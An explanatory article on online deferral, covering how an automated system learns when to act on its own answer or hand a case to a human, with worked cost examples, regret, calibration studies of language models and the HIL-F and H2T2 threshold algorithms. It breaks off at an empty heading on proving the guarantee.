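# Learning When to Defer to a Human: Online Algorithms, Offloading Cost and Regret

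## The choice between acting and asking a human

Online deferral is a machine learning problem in which an automated system receives cases one at a time and, for each, either acts on its own answer or hands the decision to a human. Asking the human always carries a penalty, called the offloading cost. Acting carries no penalty if the answer is right and a large one if it is wrong, but at the start nobody knows how reliable the system's answers are. Online deferral algorithms learn which cases to keep and which to hand over while the system is in use.

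Systems that divide work between a model and a human are common. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of Facebook and other platforms, where an algorithm filters out easily recognised inappropriate content and human moderators screen the rest. They expect a similar division for chest X-rays, with a model sorting the scans and radiologists complementing it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a newer case, a large language model that answers queries and can send any of them to a human reviewer.

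The learner is the algorithm that chooses whether to act or defer. Deferring means handing the decision to a human overseer.

### Costs, scores and thresholds

A round begins when a case arrives. The system produces an answer and attaches a confidence score p to it, a number between 0 and 1. The learner looks at p and chooses, and the choice has one of three costs:

| | The system's answer is right | The system's answer is wrong |
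|---|---|---|
| The learner acts | 0 | 1 |
| The learner defers | β | β |

The number β is the offloading cost. The name and the cost structure come from edge computing, where a small device can pass hard cases to a larger model on a server. *Online Algorithms for Hierarchical Inference in Deep Learning applications at the Edge* (Moothedath, Champati and Gross, 2023) uses the same three costs, and much of the field's mathematics follows its setting.

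Real costs rarely come as 0 and 1, so they need scaling first:

β = (cost of deferring − cost of a correct action) / (cost of a wrong action − cost of a correct action)

Suppose a correct action takes one minute of human time, because somebody has to file it. A deferred case takes seven minutes in all, and a wrong action takes twenty-one, mostly to find and undo the mistake. Then β = (7 − 1) / (21 − 1) = 0.3. Subtracting 1 removes the minute that every round takes whatever the learner does, and dividing by 20 scales the extra time for a wrong action to exactly 1. Multiplying by 20 and adding one minute per round converts the result back to minutes.

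The scaling only makes sense if deferring costs more than a correct action and less than a wrong one. If β were 1 or more, the learner could never gain by asking. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) treat this ordering of costs as standard in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. They also note that the cost of handing over a case may vary in reality, while most of the literature holds it constant. For example, one case may take a person two minutes and the next twenty. Moothedath and colleagues use an average to represent such fluctuations. A single scale also requires a fixed exchange rate between mistakes and human time, which is doubtful for a mistake that nobody can undo.

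The source of the score depends on the system. In an image classifier, it is usually the largest softmax value. The network's last layer assigns each class a number, the numbers add up to 1, and the class with the largest number becomes the answer. For a language model, Saketos and colleagues use self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and the score reflects how many of the answers agree. Neither score is the probability that the answer is right. For example, a language model can give the same wrong answer every time. The algorithms don't need a true probability, because they learn how the score relates to the errors.

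The learner acts if the score p is at least a threshold θ and defers to the human otherwise. It never defers if θ is 0 and always defers if θ is above every score.

Given a value for β and a record of past cases with their true answers, a simple search can find the best threshold. Moothedath and colleagues show such a record for MobileNet, a small image classifier, on a collection of photographs called Imagenette. Right answers outnumber wrong ones only above a score of roughly 0.45. The online learner starts without such a record, so it has to compare many candidate thresholds as the cases come in.

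Researchers call a candidate threshold, such as 0.45, an "expert". The term comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of learning theory in which a forecaster picks one of several options in each round and incurs that option's loss. It can be confusing because other papers use it differently. Mozannar and Sontag use "expert" for the human who takes over the decision, while in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) the expert may be a human or another model. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) use it for a predictor paired with a rule for when to abstain.

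### Eight rounds worked through

Suppose β is 0.3, as in the example with the minutes, and eight cases arrive with these scores and outcomes, listed by score: 0.20 wrong, 0.35 wrong, 0.40 right, 0.50 wrong, 0.65 right, 0.70 right, 0.85 right, 0.90 wrong. The order of arrival doesn't matter when the threshold is fixed.

The infinitely many thresholds between 0 and 1 produce only nine different sets of decisions in this example. Moving θ from 0.51 to 0.64 changes no decision, because no score lies between those values. Moothedath and colleagues prove that, in general, the total cost is constant between neighbouring scores, so n distinct scores leave at most n + 1 thresholds to compare. The total cost of each threshold is β times the number of cases that score below it, plus the number of wrong answers among cases that score at or above it.

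| Threshold θ | Cases deferred | Wrong answers acted on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.20 | 0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| above 0.20, up to 0.35 | 1 | 3 | 3.3 |
| above 0.35, up to 0.40 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 |
| above 0.40, up to 0.50 | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| above 0.50, up to 0.65 | 4 | 1 | 2.2 |
| above 0.65, up to 0.70 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| above 0.70, up to 0.85 | 6 | 1 | 2.8 |
| above 0.85, up to 0.90 | 7 | 1 | 3.1 |
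| above 0.90 | 8 | 0 | 2.4 |

On these eight cases, never deferring has a cost of 4 and always deferring has a cost of 2.4. The best fixed thresholds, those above 0.50 and up to 0.65, have a cost of 2.2. The three policies take 88, 56 and 52 minutes of human time respectively, so the best threshold saves only four minutes compared with always deferring.

The cost in the last column falls, rises, falls, rises and falls again. A learner that started with a threshold between 0.35 and 0.40, at a cost of 2.6, would find both neighbouring thresholds worse and might stop there. Many methods for learning over a continuous range assume that the cost changes smoothly. Moothedath and colleagues could not assume this, because the cost can change abruptly, as it does even with these eight cases.

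Perfect foresight would mean deferring the four wrong answers and acting on the four right ones, for a total cost of 1.2, or 32 minutes. The best threshold has a cost exactly 1 higher. It adds 0.3 by deferring the right answer at 0.40, and 0.7 by acting on the wrong answer at 0.90 when asking would have cost 0.3. A threshold can avoid the second loss only by deferring all eight cases, because the wrong answer at 0.90 has the highest score.

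### Regret

Regret is the standard measure of a learner's performance in this theory. It is the learner's expected total cost minus the total cost of a benchmark, usually the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight, once all the outcomes are known. These learners make some of their choices at random, and the expected cost is an average over those random choices only. The sequence of cases can be arbitrary.

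The benchmark has a total cost of 2.2 on the eight cases. A learner that always defers has a regret of 0.2, and one that decides each round by a fair coin flip has an expected cost of 3.2 and a regret of 1. A learner with perfect foresight would have a regret of −1. Regret can be negative because the benchmark must use one threshold for all eight cases, while a learner can decide each case separately.

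Zero regret means doing as well as the benchmark, which lets the error at 0.90 through. Eight definite choices can add up to 2.2 only with four deferrals and one wrong action, so a learner that ends these eight rounds with exactly zero regret has certainly acted on a wrong answer. The learner that always defers has higher regret but lets no error through. An overseer who worries mostly about confident mistakes might well prefer it, even though it takes four extra minutes. That preference implies that a wrong action should count for more than 1, and with a different β the ranking could change. But regret is calculated with β fixed and measures only the total.

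No learner can match the hindsight benchmark from the first round on, so the guarantees concern how fast regret grows. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds n. Duy, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* that the regret per round then tends to zero. If regret grows like the square root of n, for instance, it is about 10 after 100 rounds and about 1,000 after a million, so the regret per round drops from 0.1 to 0.001. By contrast, the learner that always defers has linear regret if the same eight cases repeat forever. Its regret rises by 0.2 with every repetition, or 0.025 per round, and the average never improves.

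Under sublinear regret, the learner's average cost approaches the benchmark's, which can be high. In the repeating stream, the best fixed threshold has an average cost of 0.275 per round, compared with 0.15 for perfect foresight. A learner that settled on that threshold would act on 125 wrong answers in every 1,000 rounds while adding no further regret.

Regret can also be measured against other benchmarks, so a regret bound means little unless its benchmark is stated. Saketos and colleagues compare their learner with the best policy for someone who knows how accurate the language model is at each confidence level, but not which individual answers are wrong. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* measures regret in two ways, against the best routing rule in hindsight and against an oracle that picks the action with the lowest expected cost in each round.

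### What the learner gets to see

To learn about a threshold, the learner needs to know whether the system's answers were right. Under full feedback, it finds this out after every round. Since the cost depends only on the score and the outcome, it can then calculate the cost of every candidate threshold for that round, including those it did not use. Moothedath and colleagues use full feedback mainly as an intermediate step in their analysis, but they mention situations that come close to it, such as a system that assists a human who marks each answer as right or wrong, or one where the correct answer becomes known only later. Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024), in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, add investment decisions, where market data can show afterwards how the portfolio not chosen would have done.

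Deferral-only feedback is harder to learn from, because the system's answer is checked only in the rounds the learner defers. On the eight cases, a learner using the best threshold would see the outcomes at 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50, three wrong answers and one right, but not the other four. The unseen error at 0.90 adds 1 to its total cost, so it can't calculate that total. It can find out more about high scores only by deferring some cases that the threshold would have kept, at a cost of β each, and a good part of the theory concerns how often to do that.

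Deferral-only feedback is probably the more realistic of the two for an overseer, because people review the cases sent to them. Some wrong actions do surface later, through a complaint or an accident, so many actual systems must lie somewhere in between. Saketos and colleagues assume deferral-only feedback that is delayed until a reviewer gets to the case.

Related work considers two other feedback patterns. Cortes and colleagues study nearly the opposite case, in which the learner sees the correct label only when it does *not* abstain. Their example is a doctor who can either make a diagnosis or abstain by ordering more tests. Reid and colleagues also treat a case where the learner sees only how well the chosen decision-maker, machine or human, performed. These differences strongly affect which performance guarantees are possible. A learner that acts too often still discovers its errors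 in the setting of Cortes and colleagues, but under deferral-only feedback, acting too often deprives it of the information it needs to learn.

### Where the problem comes from

The option to decline a case is much older than the online version. Cortes and colleagues trace it to two works by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. The later one, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derives an optimum rule for rejecting cases in pattern recognition and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. This setting assigns a penalty to rejection but does not describe what happens to a case afterward. Later work has suggested what the penalty might represent. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of additional medical tests and the transfer of a telephone caller to a customer representative.

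Chow's rule requires the true probability of an error, which it compares with the cost of a rejection. Hendrickx and colleagues warn against using the rule when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are. The threshold then has to be learned.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, studied models that pass rejected cases to a decision-maker, and called this "learning to defer". They argued that whether a model should defer depends on how good the human is as well as on the model's own uncertainty. In their hypothetical example, a model that detects melanoma does badly on a type without pigment, but should still answer if the doctor does even worse on that type. They also proved that learning to defer reduces to the older problem of learning with a fixed penalty for rejection when the human's loss is the same on every example. Mozannar and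 Sontag later gave a method with stronger guarantees that trains the classifier and the deferral rule together.

All of this happens before deployment. Mozannar and Sontag's method needs samples that each contain a case, the true answer and the human's answer. Reid and colleagues object that such data are expensive when the humans are highly skilled, and that in fields like content moderation the cases keep changing after training. They describe the online setting as an open problem in the learning-to-defer literature.

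Engineers developed an online version with a learned threshold to deal with a different shortage, that of computing resources on small devices. In the example of Moothedath and colleagues, a version of MobileNet that fits into half a megabyte correctly classifies 39.5% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test collection. A model thousands of times larger reaches 91%, but it runs on a server, and sending each image there takes energy and time. The device therefore runs the small model first and uses the threshold to decide which images to send, with β as the offloading cost.

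This is partly a step back from learning to defer, because a constant β is Chow's fixed penalty again. By the theorem of Madras and colleagues, it is equivalent to assuming a decision-maker whose loss never varies. That is a fair approximation for a server. Moothedath and colleagues treat the server's answer as the truth, which is sensible because the device can't check it, and they extend the analysis to an imperfect server in an appendix. Saketos and colleagues make the same assumption about people, so their reviewers always give the correct answer.

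The assumption is much stronger when applied to people. Duy and colleagues note that clinicians are available only during their shifts and may become less accurate as they tire. A human's error can also affect later decisions. In the melanoma example, the doctor is least accurate on the cases the machine finds hardest, which are the ones a threshold sends to the doctor. A learner that takes the doctor's verdict as the truth would then record some of the machine's correct answers as mistakes, raise the threshold and defer more of these cases.

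## When a question is worth its cost

A wrong action costs 1, a right one costs 0, and deferring costs β. Acting on an answer that is wrong with probability e therefore has an expected cost of e. If the learner knew e in every case, it could minimize its expected cost by deferring when e is greater than β and acting when e is smaller.

Turning this into a threshold requires a calibrated confidence score, one that equals the chance of being right. For example, 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. If the score is p, the chance of error is 1 − p, which exceeds β exactly when p is below 1 − β, so the best threshold is 1 − β.

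An answer with a calibrated score of 0.8 is wrong one time in five. If β is 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 and the learner defers, because 0.05 is less than the expected cost of acting, 0.2. If β is 0.3, the threshold drops to 0.7 and the learner acts. If β is 0.7, the threshold is 0.3, and the learner asks only about answers that are more than 70% likely to be wrong. A calibrated system never gives such answers to yes-or-no questions, since the more likely of two options has a probability of at least 0.5, so asking no longer lowers its expected cost once β reaches 0.5. A classifier with a thousand classes can still have a top score below 0.3.

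*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models that hand decisions to a person. Each deferred case has a labour cost, and each wrong action has an error cost. Deferring is cheaper when the labour cost is less than (1 − p) times the error cost, which is when p is below 1 − (labour cost / error cost). If an error costs four times as much as a deferral, the threshold is 0.75.

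For yes-or-no questions this is Chow's rule, which doesn't require knowing the exact probability of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if asking costs 0.2, it is enough to know that this probability is above 0.8. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

### Scores that are not probabilities

If the score is uncalibrated, 1 − β is the wrong threshold for deferring. Suppose the cost of asking, β, is 0.3 and every score is 0.2 too high. A learner with a threshold of 0.7 then defers only when its true chance of being right is below 0.5. It will act on an answer that has a 45% chance of being wrong, at an expected cost of 0.45, when asking would have cost 0.3. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias shifts the effective threshold by exactly the size of the bias, and that the expected cost rises with the bias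 in either direction.

An unnecessary question adds at most β to the learner's loss, while acting when it should have asked can add up to 1 − β. If β is 0.05, the worst-case loss from overconfidence is nineteen times that from underconfidence.

Real biases can be much larger than 0.2. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state that chance for each one. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. Its average stated chance was 62%, but it solved only 9 of the 87 problems that remained after an audit, or about 10%.

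| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The study, which was not about deferral, is a good test of the formula if we count each attempt as an action and each failure as a wrong action. With β at 0.3, the formula gives a threshold of 0.7, so the learner acts on 26 problems and defers the other 61. The stated chances imply about 6 failures among the 26, but there were 20. The total cost is 20 + 61 × 0.3 = 38.3, compared with 26.1 for deferring every problem.

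The scores were still informative, since a solved problem had a higher score than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. With β at 0.7, the formula gives a threshold of 0.3, the learner attempts all 87 problems, and the cost is 78. A threshold of 0.8 would have reduced the cost to 60.6, slightly below the 60.9 for always deferring. With only nine successes, that margin means little by itself, but the example shows that the best threshold for inaccurate probabilities can be far from 1 − β.

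Hard conjectures are an extreme case, but models' stated confidence can also be unreliable on ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Five of the models did worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Another audit, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), looked at the answers GPT-5.6 Sol was surest of and found that its average stated confidence was about 98%, but only about 82% were right. With β at 0.05, a learner that relied on the stated confidence would act instead of asking, at an expected cost of about 0.18 per answer. A provisional re-scoring left fewer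 wrong answers, so the gap may be somewhat smaller. In the same audit, Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, except for mild overconfidence when the evidence was buried.

One remedy is to correct the scores before using them. The online algorithms instead keep the scores as they are and learn the threshold directly. The best threshold is then the score at which the error rate crosses β. Using this threshold gives the optimal rule only if the error rate falls steadily as the score rises. If the error rate goes up and down along the scale, no single threshold can separate the cases worth asking about from the rest.

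### A human who makes mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that the human is always right. Moothedath and colleagues drop the corresponding assumption about their server in an appendix, and their result also applies to people. If the human errs with probability δ, and each error adds a cost of γ on the same scale as β, then deferring a case has an expected cost of β + δγ. This sum replaces β everywhere, so the threshold for a calibrated score becomes 1 − β − δγ.

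In the earlier example with the minutes, β was 0.3 and a wrong action took 20 extra minutes to find and undo. If the human is wrong 10% of the time and a human mistake takes the same 20 minutes, then γ is 1, the effective price of deferring is 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4, and the threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.6. But human mistakes might well take longer to fix. Perhaps nobody looks at a case again once a person has signed it off, so an error goes unnoticed for longer and takes 80 extra minutes to fix. Then γ is 4, the effective price is 0.3 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.7, and the threshold is only 0.3.

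When the effective price is above 1, asking is never worthwhile, because acting without asking leads to a smaller loss even if the answer is certain to be wrong. With β at 0.3 and γ at 1, the effective price exceeds 1 only if the human is wrong more than 70% of the time. With γ at 4, an error rate above 17.5% is enough.

The correction also weakens the case for deferring everything. On the eight earlier cases, always deferring had a total cost of 2.4, compared with 2.2 for the best threshold. At an effective cost of 0.4 per deferral, these totals rise to 3.2 and 2.6, and always deferring no longer guarantees that every error is caught.

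*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) finds an equivalent threshold for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one. The threshold equals the larger model's accuracy minus the ratio of the cost of escalation to the cost of an error. The small model can also hand over partway through an answer. In that case the threshold is higher early on, because stopping saves the computation the rest of the answer would need.

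All of these formulas apply the human's average error rate to every case. Moothedath and colleagues also assume that the server's errors are independent from one case to the next and unrelated to the small model's answer, which is doubtful when the server is replaced by a person. Suppose the human is wrong 10% of the time overall but 50% of the time on a certain kind of case, where the system is wrong 60% of the time. With β at 0.3 and γ at 1, the average error rate gives a threshold of 0.4, so the learner defers on these cases. But the expected cost of deferring on them is actually 0.8, compared with 0.6 for acting.

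Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that deferring a set of cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on those cases, whatever the system's overall accuracy. In their test, which predicted when the Columbia River gets too warm for salmon, the reviewer had to be more than about 93% accurate for deferral to help.

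### When misses cost more than false alarms

Giving every error the same weight is often too crude. In cancer screening, missing a cancer does more harm than sending a healthy patient for another scan. When the two kinds of error have different weights, the learner needs two thresholds.

Let f be the calibrated probability that the thing the system looks for is present, a the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of a(1 − f), and staying silent has an expected cost of mf. Deferring is cheaper than both when

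β/m < f < 1 − β/a

Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge* that this rule is optimal. In their experiments, a false alarm costs 0.7 and a miss costs 1. If the cost of deferring, β, is 0.3, the system should stay silent when the probability that an alarm is warranted is below 0.3, defer when it is between 0.3 and about 0.57, and raise the alarm when it is higher.

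A single confidence threshold can't determine when to ask if misses and false alarms have different costs. Probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65 both mean that the system is 65% sure of the likelier answer. But staying silent at 0.35 has an expected cost of 0.35, which is more than the cost of asking, while raising the alarm at 0.65 has an expected cost of about 0.25, which is less. The range of probabilities that justify asking is empty once β reaches am/(a + m), here about 0.41, a lower limit than when every error costs 1.

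Yu and colleagues use more lopsided costs, which they chose as an illustration and did not measure. Missing a dangerously warm day costs 100, a false alarm costs 3, and a review costs 1. If the prediction is "safe", the only possible error is a miss, so asking a perfect reviewer lowers the expected cost when the chance of error is above 1%. If the prediction is "too warm", the chance of error must be above 33%.

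Their results also show that deferral depends heavily on accurate probabilities near the threshold. They built a risk model from six groups of signals, and it ranked errors slightly better than the predictor's own confidence did. Yet deferral based on this model cost 0.567 per day, while Chow's confidence rule cost 0.416. The risk model had to estimate risks of around 1% from 1,195 days of data, and it sent 44% of days for review, compared with 31% under Chow's rule. Shaikh reaches a similar conclusion from theory, with a bound on excess cost that depends on how well calibrated the estimate of success is, and argues that better calibration helps more than a cleverer routing rule.

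When the scores are uncalibrated, the two thresholds have to be learned together. The algorithm for this is H2T2, which Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues introduce in the same paper. It rounds scores to a fixed grid and gives every possible pair of thresholds an equal weight at the start. With the 16 score levels in their experiments, there are 136 pairs. A round then goes as follows:

1. The system produces a score. Each pair of thresholds would respond to it by staying silent, deferring or raising the alarm.
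2. H2T2 adds up the weights behind each response and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to those totals.
3. It occasionally defers anyway, to find out about cases it would otherwise never have checked.
4. It reduces the weight of each pair according to an estimate of what that pair's response would have cost. The learning rate η sets how sharply.

The regret of H2T2, compared with the best fixed pair in hindsight, grows no faster than n^(2/3) over n rounds. Leaving out constants, that is 100 after a thousand rounds and 10,000 after a million, so the regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The constants matter over shorter runs. For 10,000 rounds with 136 pairs and a question cost β of 0.3, the upper bound on regret is about 0.13 per round, more than 40% of β. This bound holds even for the worst possible sequence of cases, and Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues note that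 the learning rate that minimizes it may not be the best for a particular stream.

They tested H2T2 on medical images, phishing websites and pictures of cats and dogs, among other data, with 10,000 samples in each run. They mainly compared it with the earlier online algorithm that learns a single threshold. H2T2's costs were up to 55% lower, although the improvement on the phishing data was marginal. On two datasets it also beat the best single threshold chosen in hindsight. No online method with one threshold could be expected to do that, so the gain comes from the second threshold.

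The 55% saving is for β = 0.6, an offloading cost at which a calibrated system with these error costs would never defer. Much of that saving probably comes from better choices about when to raise the alarm, and little from better choices about which cases to defer. Fixed policies sometimes did better. On the phishing data, never deferring had a lower cost once β was above 0.3, but a user would not know this in advance.

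One experiment deliberately used a classifier trained on chest scans to judge images of breast tissue. The classifier was right only 45% of the time, and 38% of its answers were misses. H2T2 cut misses to below 1%, but false alarms rose to 28%. That is a good trade for an overseer who fears misses above all, and H2T2 achieved it with no information that the classifier had been trained on a different kind of image.

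### The thresholds language models already have

A language model working as an agent makes this same choice each time it decides whether to go ahead or stop to ask, usually without anyone having set a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the threshold implied by its behaviour. They tested eight models on four prediction tasks with recorded human decisions to compare against: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a check.

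In the first turn of each test, the model read a case and made a prediction. In the second, it saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. To separate the model's threshold for escalating from its estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers included an outside estimate of accuracy in the prompt, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. They varied this figure, fitted a straight line to the escalation rate, and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. They call this the implicit threshold. Subtracting the threshold from 1 gives the escalation cost that would justify it.

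| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied β |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 0.19 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | below 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | below 0 |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalated much more readily than the smaller one, while the smaller GPT-5 model escalated more readily than the larger one.

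None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the basic prompt did not mention costs. The straight line is also a rough summary, and some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. Still, swapping one model for another could change the number of questions a person receives severalfold, even with the same instructions.

The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A model could also be overconfident and still escalate most of the time, as Mixtral 8x7B did.

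To test remedies, the researchers told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They counted how often each model made the better choice between answering and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
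| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs had little effect on Qwen unless the model was also allowed to reason about them. Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained the same Qwen model on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then chose correctly in nearly every case, including on the film data, which it had not seen in training.

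This success is limited because the prompt contained the error rate. When the researchers removed it, the model used an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly. Fine-tuning had taught it to apply the rule 1 − β but not to estimate its own error rate. Without the error rate in the prompt, its choices were right about 84% of the time overall, but only 48% to 68% of the time at a cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters.

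A newer experiment is consistent with this. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer decide how much of another AI's draft to check against company filings. Given the true error rate and the costs, the reviewer switched from checking nothing to checking everything near the point where checking became worthwhile. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the correct rate.

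### Costs in dollars

Few studies put prices on both asking a human and making an error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does so for content moderation, where a language model labels posts and videos and can pass them to human reviewers. The paper prices a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly wage, and an undetected error as the expected loss from customers who leave because of it. A review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error, so asking saves money only when the model is more likely to be wrong than right.

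The team trained a second, simpler model to predict whether the language model's label was correct, based on the language model's output probabilities, its stated confidence, and flags for missing evidence or unclear policy. With GPT-4o-mini on a set of text posts, the cheapest standard measure of uncertainty led to 331 reviews and a reported cost of $132. The second model reduced this to 148 reviews and $38, compared with $127 for never asking for a review. The gains were smaller on videos, and for some models there were none.

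The $38 understates what a moderation team would have spent, because the study's formula gives a credit for each error a reviewer catches and also charges for each one missed, so catching an error counts twice. With 150 errors in the test set, an error costs about 85 cents and a review about 54 cents, so the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The published figures imply that the remaining errors add roughly $40, which brings the total close to the $127 for never asking. The new method clearly beats the older measures of uncertainty, which wasted money on unnecessary reviews, but at this price it saves little over having no human review.

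The double counting also affects the threshold. With a calibrated score and β at 0.64, the best threshold would be 0.36, but the study's formula gives 0.68. The thresholds the team found by trial on separate data were near 0.5.

The result depends heavily on the cost assigned to an error. Bachar and colleagues count the company's lost business but not any harm to the people who see the content. If that harm made an error ten times as costly, β would fall to 0.064 and the threshold for a calibrated score would rise to about 0.94. They also keep the costs of an error and a review fixed, though they acknowledge that real costs vary with the severity of the error and the expertise of the reviewer. A review also becomes more expensive when reviewers already have a queue.

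## Learning the threshold when every outcome is revealed

When the scores are uncalibrated, the learner has to find the best threshold from the cases. This is easiest under full feedback, where it can keep a running total of the loss each candidate threshold would have incurred. It still needs a rule for turning these totals into decisions.

Follow-the-leader, the obvious rule of using the threshold with the lowest total cost so far, can fail badly. Suppose β is 0.3 and every case has the same score, so a threshold either acts on all of them or defers all of them. Ten answers arrive in this order: right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right. Acting on all ten costs 3, and so does deferring all ten. Follow-the-leader, with a coin flip to decide the first case, acts on all three wrong answers and defers at least six of the seven right ones, for an expected cost of 4.95.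 The two policies are then tied again, so if the pattern repeats for 10,000 cases, regret reaches 1,950.

Every deterministic rule has this weakness, because someone who knows the rule can construct a sequence that defeats it. The usual remedy is to choose the threshold at random, giving higher probability to thresholds that have done well.

### Exponential weights

The standard way to set those odds is exponential weights, also called Hedge. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the learner multiplies each candidate's weight by e^(−η × cost), where η is the learning rate and the cost is what that candidate would have incurred in the round. A candidate's weight is therefore e^(−η × total cost so far). In the next round, the learner picks a candidate with probability proportional to its weight.

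How much more often the learner picks one threshold than another depends only on the difference between their total costs. If the totals so far are 50 and 60, a learning rate of 0.1 makes the learner pick the threshold with the lower total e, or about 2.7, times as often as the other. A learning rate of 1 raises this ratio to about 22,000, which is nearly the same as follow-the-leader.

The method needs a finite list of candidates, but there are infinitely many thresholds between 0 and 1. Cohen and Mannor (2017), in *Online Learning with Many Experts*, point out that if the number of candidates is exponential in the number of rounds, every learner has linear regret in the worst case. Thresholds are easier to handle because most of them behave identically.

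### How HIL-F works

Moothedath and colleagues use this fact in HIL-F, their algorithm for full feedback. It gives a weight to every threshold in [0, 1], and all the weights start at 1. When a score p arrives, the learner could draw a threshold at random according to the weights and compare it with p. But the decision depends only on which side of p the threshold falls, so HIL-F skips the draw and acts with probability

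q = (total weight of thresholds up to p) / (total weight of all thresholds)

Both totals are areas under a curve, and they can be computed exactly, without the numerical integration that such areas normally require. Thresholds with no past score between them have the same total cost and therefore the same weight, so the curve is a step function. Each area is the sum, over the intervals of constant weight, of the interval's length times its weight.

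One round of HIL-F goes as follows:

1. The system produces an answer with score p. The learner adds up the rectangles to the left of p and divides by the total to get q.
2. The learner acts with probability q and otherwise defers.
3. The learner finds out whether the system's answer was right, whichever choice it made.
4. If p is a new score, the learner splits the interval that contains it at p. Both pieces keep the old weight.
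5. The learner multiplies the weight of every interval above p by e^(−ηβ), because those thresholds would have deferred. If the answer was wrong, it multiplies the weight of every interval below p by e^(−η). If the answer was right, those weights stay as they are.

Three of the eight cases from the earlier example show the effect. They arrive in the order 0.70 (right), 0.50 (wrong), 0.65 (right). Here β is 0.3 and η is 1. This value of η is far too high in practice, but it makes the changes visible.

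| Thresholds | Weight at the start | After 0.70, right | After 0.50, wrong | After 0.65, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 to 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

In the first round all weights are equal, so the probability of acting equals the score, 0.70. In the second round it is 0.50 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.74), or about 0.54. In the third it is (0.50 × 0.37 + 0.15 × 0.74) / (0.50 × 0.37 + 0.20 × 0.74 + 0.30 × 0.55), or about 0.59. After three cases, the thresholds between 0.50 and 0.65 have the largest weight. These are also the best thresholds over all eight cases, but after only three cases that match is luck.

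Each round adds at most one interval, so the work per round grows slowly. The learner could instead use a fixed grid fine enough that no two different scores share a cell. This gives a similar guarantee, but the learner must maintain every cell from the first round.

### Proving the guarantee

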